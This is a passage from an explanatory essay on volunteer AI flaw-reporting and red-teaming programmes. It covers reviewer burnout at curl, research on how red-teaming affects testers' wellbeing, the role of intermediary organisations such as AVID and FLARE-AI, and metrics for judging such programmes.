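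Some readers objected to the account requirement. One said they would never report a vulnerability if they had to register, and another pointed out that researchers in legal danger may want to stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. A pseudonymous account is a reasonable compromise because the team can ask questions and keep a record without knowing who the person is. Many of curl's reporters already use such accounts.

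A small project should also change some steps of the process. It could replace the two-week promise with a public notice that gives the length of the queue or announces that reports are closed until August. It could limit each person to two open reports, as curl does for proposed code changes, and ask anyone with a long list to send the worst problem first. It could also ask for a patch, since Stenberg says even one that gets 80% of the way helps.

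The project can also recruit people who already know the code. More than 150 people contribute code to curl in a typical year, and at least ten of them make more than ten changes each. Minor reports are now public, so these contributors could assess them without joining the security team or seeing anything secret. Stenberg has invited everyone to comment, but asking ten people by name would probably work better.

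### Strain on reviewers and testers

In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that worthless reports were taking a serious mental toll. That spring, the reports were much better, but the pressure was worse. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost every day on the reports. He typically worked 50 hours a week, including late evenings, but was now working more than ever, and his wife worried about his hours for the first time. He found the list of possible vulnerabilities he hadn't yet examined stressful, and he was concerned for his teammates.

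This is one person's account, but it suggests that filtering out bad reports isn't enough to protect reviewers. Good reports are harder to put off, because maintainers feel responsible for their software's users. Reviewers also need a limit on the total number of reports and weeks off from reports at regular intervals. Curl's July break gave its whole team time off from reports at once.

Testers face a different risk, because they may have to read violent, sexual or hateful material and think like someone who wants to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how this affects them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) later measured these effects directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people who had attended South Korean regional universities, which many Koreans look down on,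 and asked them to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to express that prejudice.

The participants' distress rose sharply, and they came to believe that others saw their group less favourably, although their individual self-esteem hardly changed. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting other people. The study had no comparison group, and it doesn't show how long the distress lasted because the researchers measured it straight after the task. Reactions might be worse at an event that admits anyone, because the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

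Evidence about longer exposure comes mostly from content moderators, who review disturbing posts for a living. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed two samples of moderators. About a quarter had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and more than 40% had symptoms suggesting depression. Those who thought their workplace cared less about wellbeing tended to be more depressed. These rates shouldn't be applied to a volunteer who tests a chatbot for a weekend, since moderators may see such material all day for years.

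Red-teamers also have to produce harmful content, which may make them feel guilty. *AURA* (2024) draws on a survey of 67 content workers, nine of them red-teamers, and on 22 interviews. People who worked with harmful content for longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The interviews suggested that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) looked to other professions for ways to protect red-teamers. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, so a red-teamer might use a separate computer profile for testing and talk with colleagues afterwards about how it felt. Social workers do better with varied cases, so red-teamers could rotate between subjects. War photographers learn their own warning signs and limit what they look at. Moderators are more motivated when they hear what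 their work achieved, so a developer could tell testers which safeguards it changed because of their work.

These proposals are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues didn't test them on red-teamers. They cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were no less distressed. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek help, so this isn't good evidence against the services.

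A volunteer programme can easily copy several protections. Kim and colleagues warned people what they might see, let them stop at any time with full pay, and gave them a break and a debriefing. Snap admitted only adults and asked in advance what they were comfortable with, and HackerOne's software blurred harmful images until the tester chose to look. Organisers should also set a time limit. Nobody knows the right limit, but the participants who wanted to continue after 45 minutes show why volunteers shouldn't make the choice alone.

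The best way to protect volunteers may be to reduce how much they have to read. Once someone has found a failure, an AI agent can write variations and a grader can sort most of the answers. One red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* also preferred running prepared prompts because it was reassuring not to have thought them up.

Confidentiality agreements can make a bad experience worse if testers think they can't tell anyone about it. Pendse and colleagues note that the agreements may not cover feelings. OpenAI's agreement for its biology bounty covers communications as well as prompts, so a tester might reasonably be unsure what they can discuss. A developer could settle this by stating in the agreement that testers may discuss how the work affected them.

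### What go-betweens can do

A developer can't be a neutral judge of complaints about its own model, and it has little reason to tell competitors about a flaw they may share. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another. An outside organisation can judge complaints neutrally and alert other developers, and it can also recruit people who wouldn't work for an AI company.

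The three best-known groups do different things. The AI Village runs events where beginners can learn from experts. Humane Intelligence finds participants for public exercises, such as those for NIST and Singapore. It has also run its own contest on predicting which prompts would lead a model into errors or bias, and says it offered $10,000 in prizes at beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains a database, AVID, and plans a new release every week or two. Security, policy and engineering teams can use AVID to classify the same failure in their own terms. A developer would struggle to keep such a record for the whole industry, and might lose interest in flaws in its old models.

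Singh and colleagues also value public events because they teach people how AI systems fail. A developer that pays only for valid reports has no reason to fund that teaching, but a nonprofit can count it as a success.

None of these groups can make a developer fix anything. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues for a coordination centre to handle flaws that affect several companies. FLARE-AI could do part of this job by sending one report to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But they released FLARE-AI in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University already coordinates fixes for software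 vulnerabilities, and the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains how the center could do the same with reports from FLARE-AI.

Go-betweens depend on AI companies for access, money or both. The AI Village's 2024 event needed Ai2's cooperation, and Ai2's staff helped to judge the reports. HackerOne earns its income from the companies whose programmes it runs. Humane Intelligence calls itself a nonprofit, but Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury* describes a public benefit corporation of the same name, a kind of company that can make a profit. Volunteers should find out which of the two is running an exercise and who is paying for it. The people involved also overlap. A Google employee, a member of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and one of the DEF CON judges helped to write the FLARE-AI paper.

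These ties don't make the groups' work unreliable, and FLARE-AI would be useless if developers refused its reports. But the groups should disclose their funding and insist on the right to publish results that a sponsor dislikes. A panel that rules on disputes should have no members from the developer.

Industry bodies can share warnings quickly but are less independent. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Companies may admit more when reports are confidential, but a volunteer whose report they dismissed would still need someone else to appeal to.

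### Measuring success

The number of reports is a poor measure, since curl's rose during both its worst year and its most productive one. Other measures are better, but a programme could improve any of them without making anyone safer:

| Measure | How it could improve for the wrong reason |
|---|---|
| Share of reports confirmed | The programme turns away newcomers and difficult claims |
| Reviewer hours per confirmed flaw | Reviewers confirm many trivial flaws |
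| Time to a verdict | Reviewers reject reports without checking them |
| Fixes that still work in later versions | The tests cover only the reporter's exact wording |
| Newcomers whose second or third report is valid | Reviewers lower their standards |
| Reviewers who stay for another year | They feel too guilty to leave |

An organiser should therefore look at several measures together, because a single one can mislead. In the capacity example, losing a third of the valid reports cut the total work from 57 hours to 47 but raised the hours per confirmed flaw from 19 to 23.5, because the reviewers confirmed two flaws a week instead of three. Similarly, an organiser can judge the time to a verdict better alongside the share of rejections that reviewers overturn on appeal.

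The most important measure is whether the model got better for the people who use it. For example, the developer could keep a hidden set of Spanish medical questions and have pharmacists grade the model's answers before and after a fix. If serious errors fell from 9% to 3%, the volunteer report that led to the fix would have been worthwhile even if it was the only good one that month. The developer should also record whether its own staff already knew about each flaw, so that it doesn't credit volunteers with work it would have done anyway.

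Experiments could show which steps of the process help. A developer might show worked examples to a randomly chosen half of new reporters, then compare the share of valid reports in the two groups. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need nearly 700 reports from each group. Collecting them would take almost a year at 30 reports a week, but HackerOne or Bugcrowd could run the same experiment across many programmes and finish much sooner.
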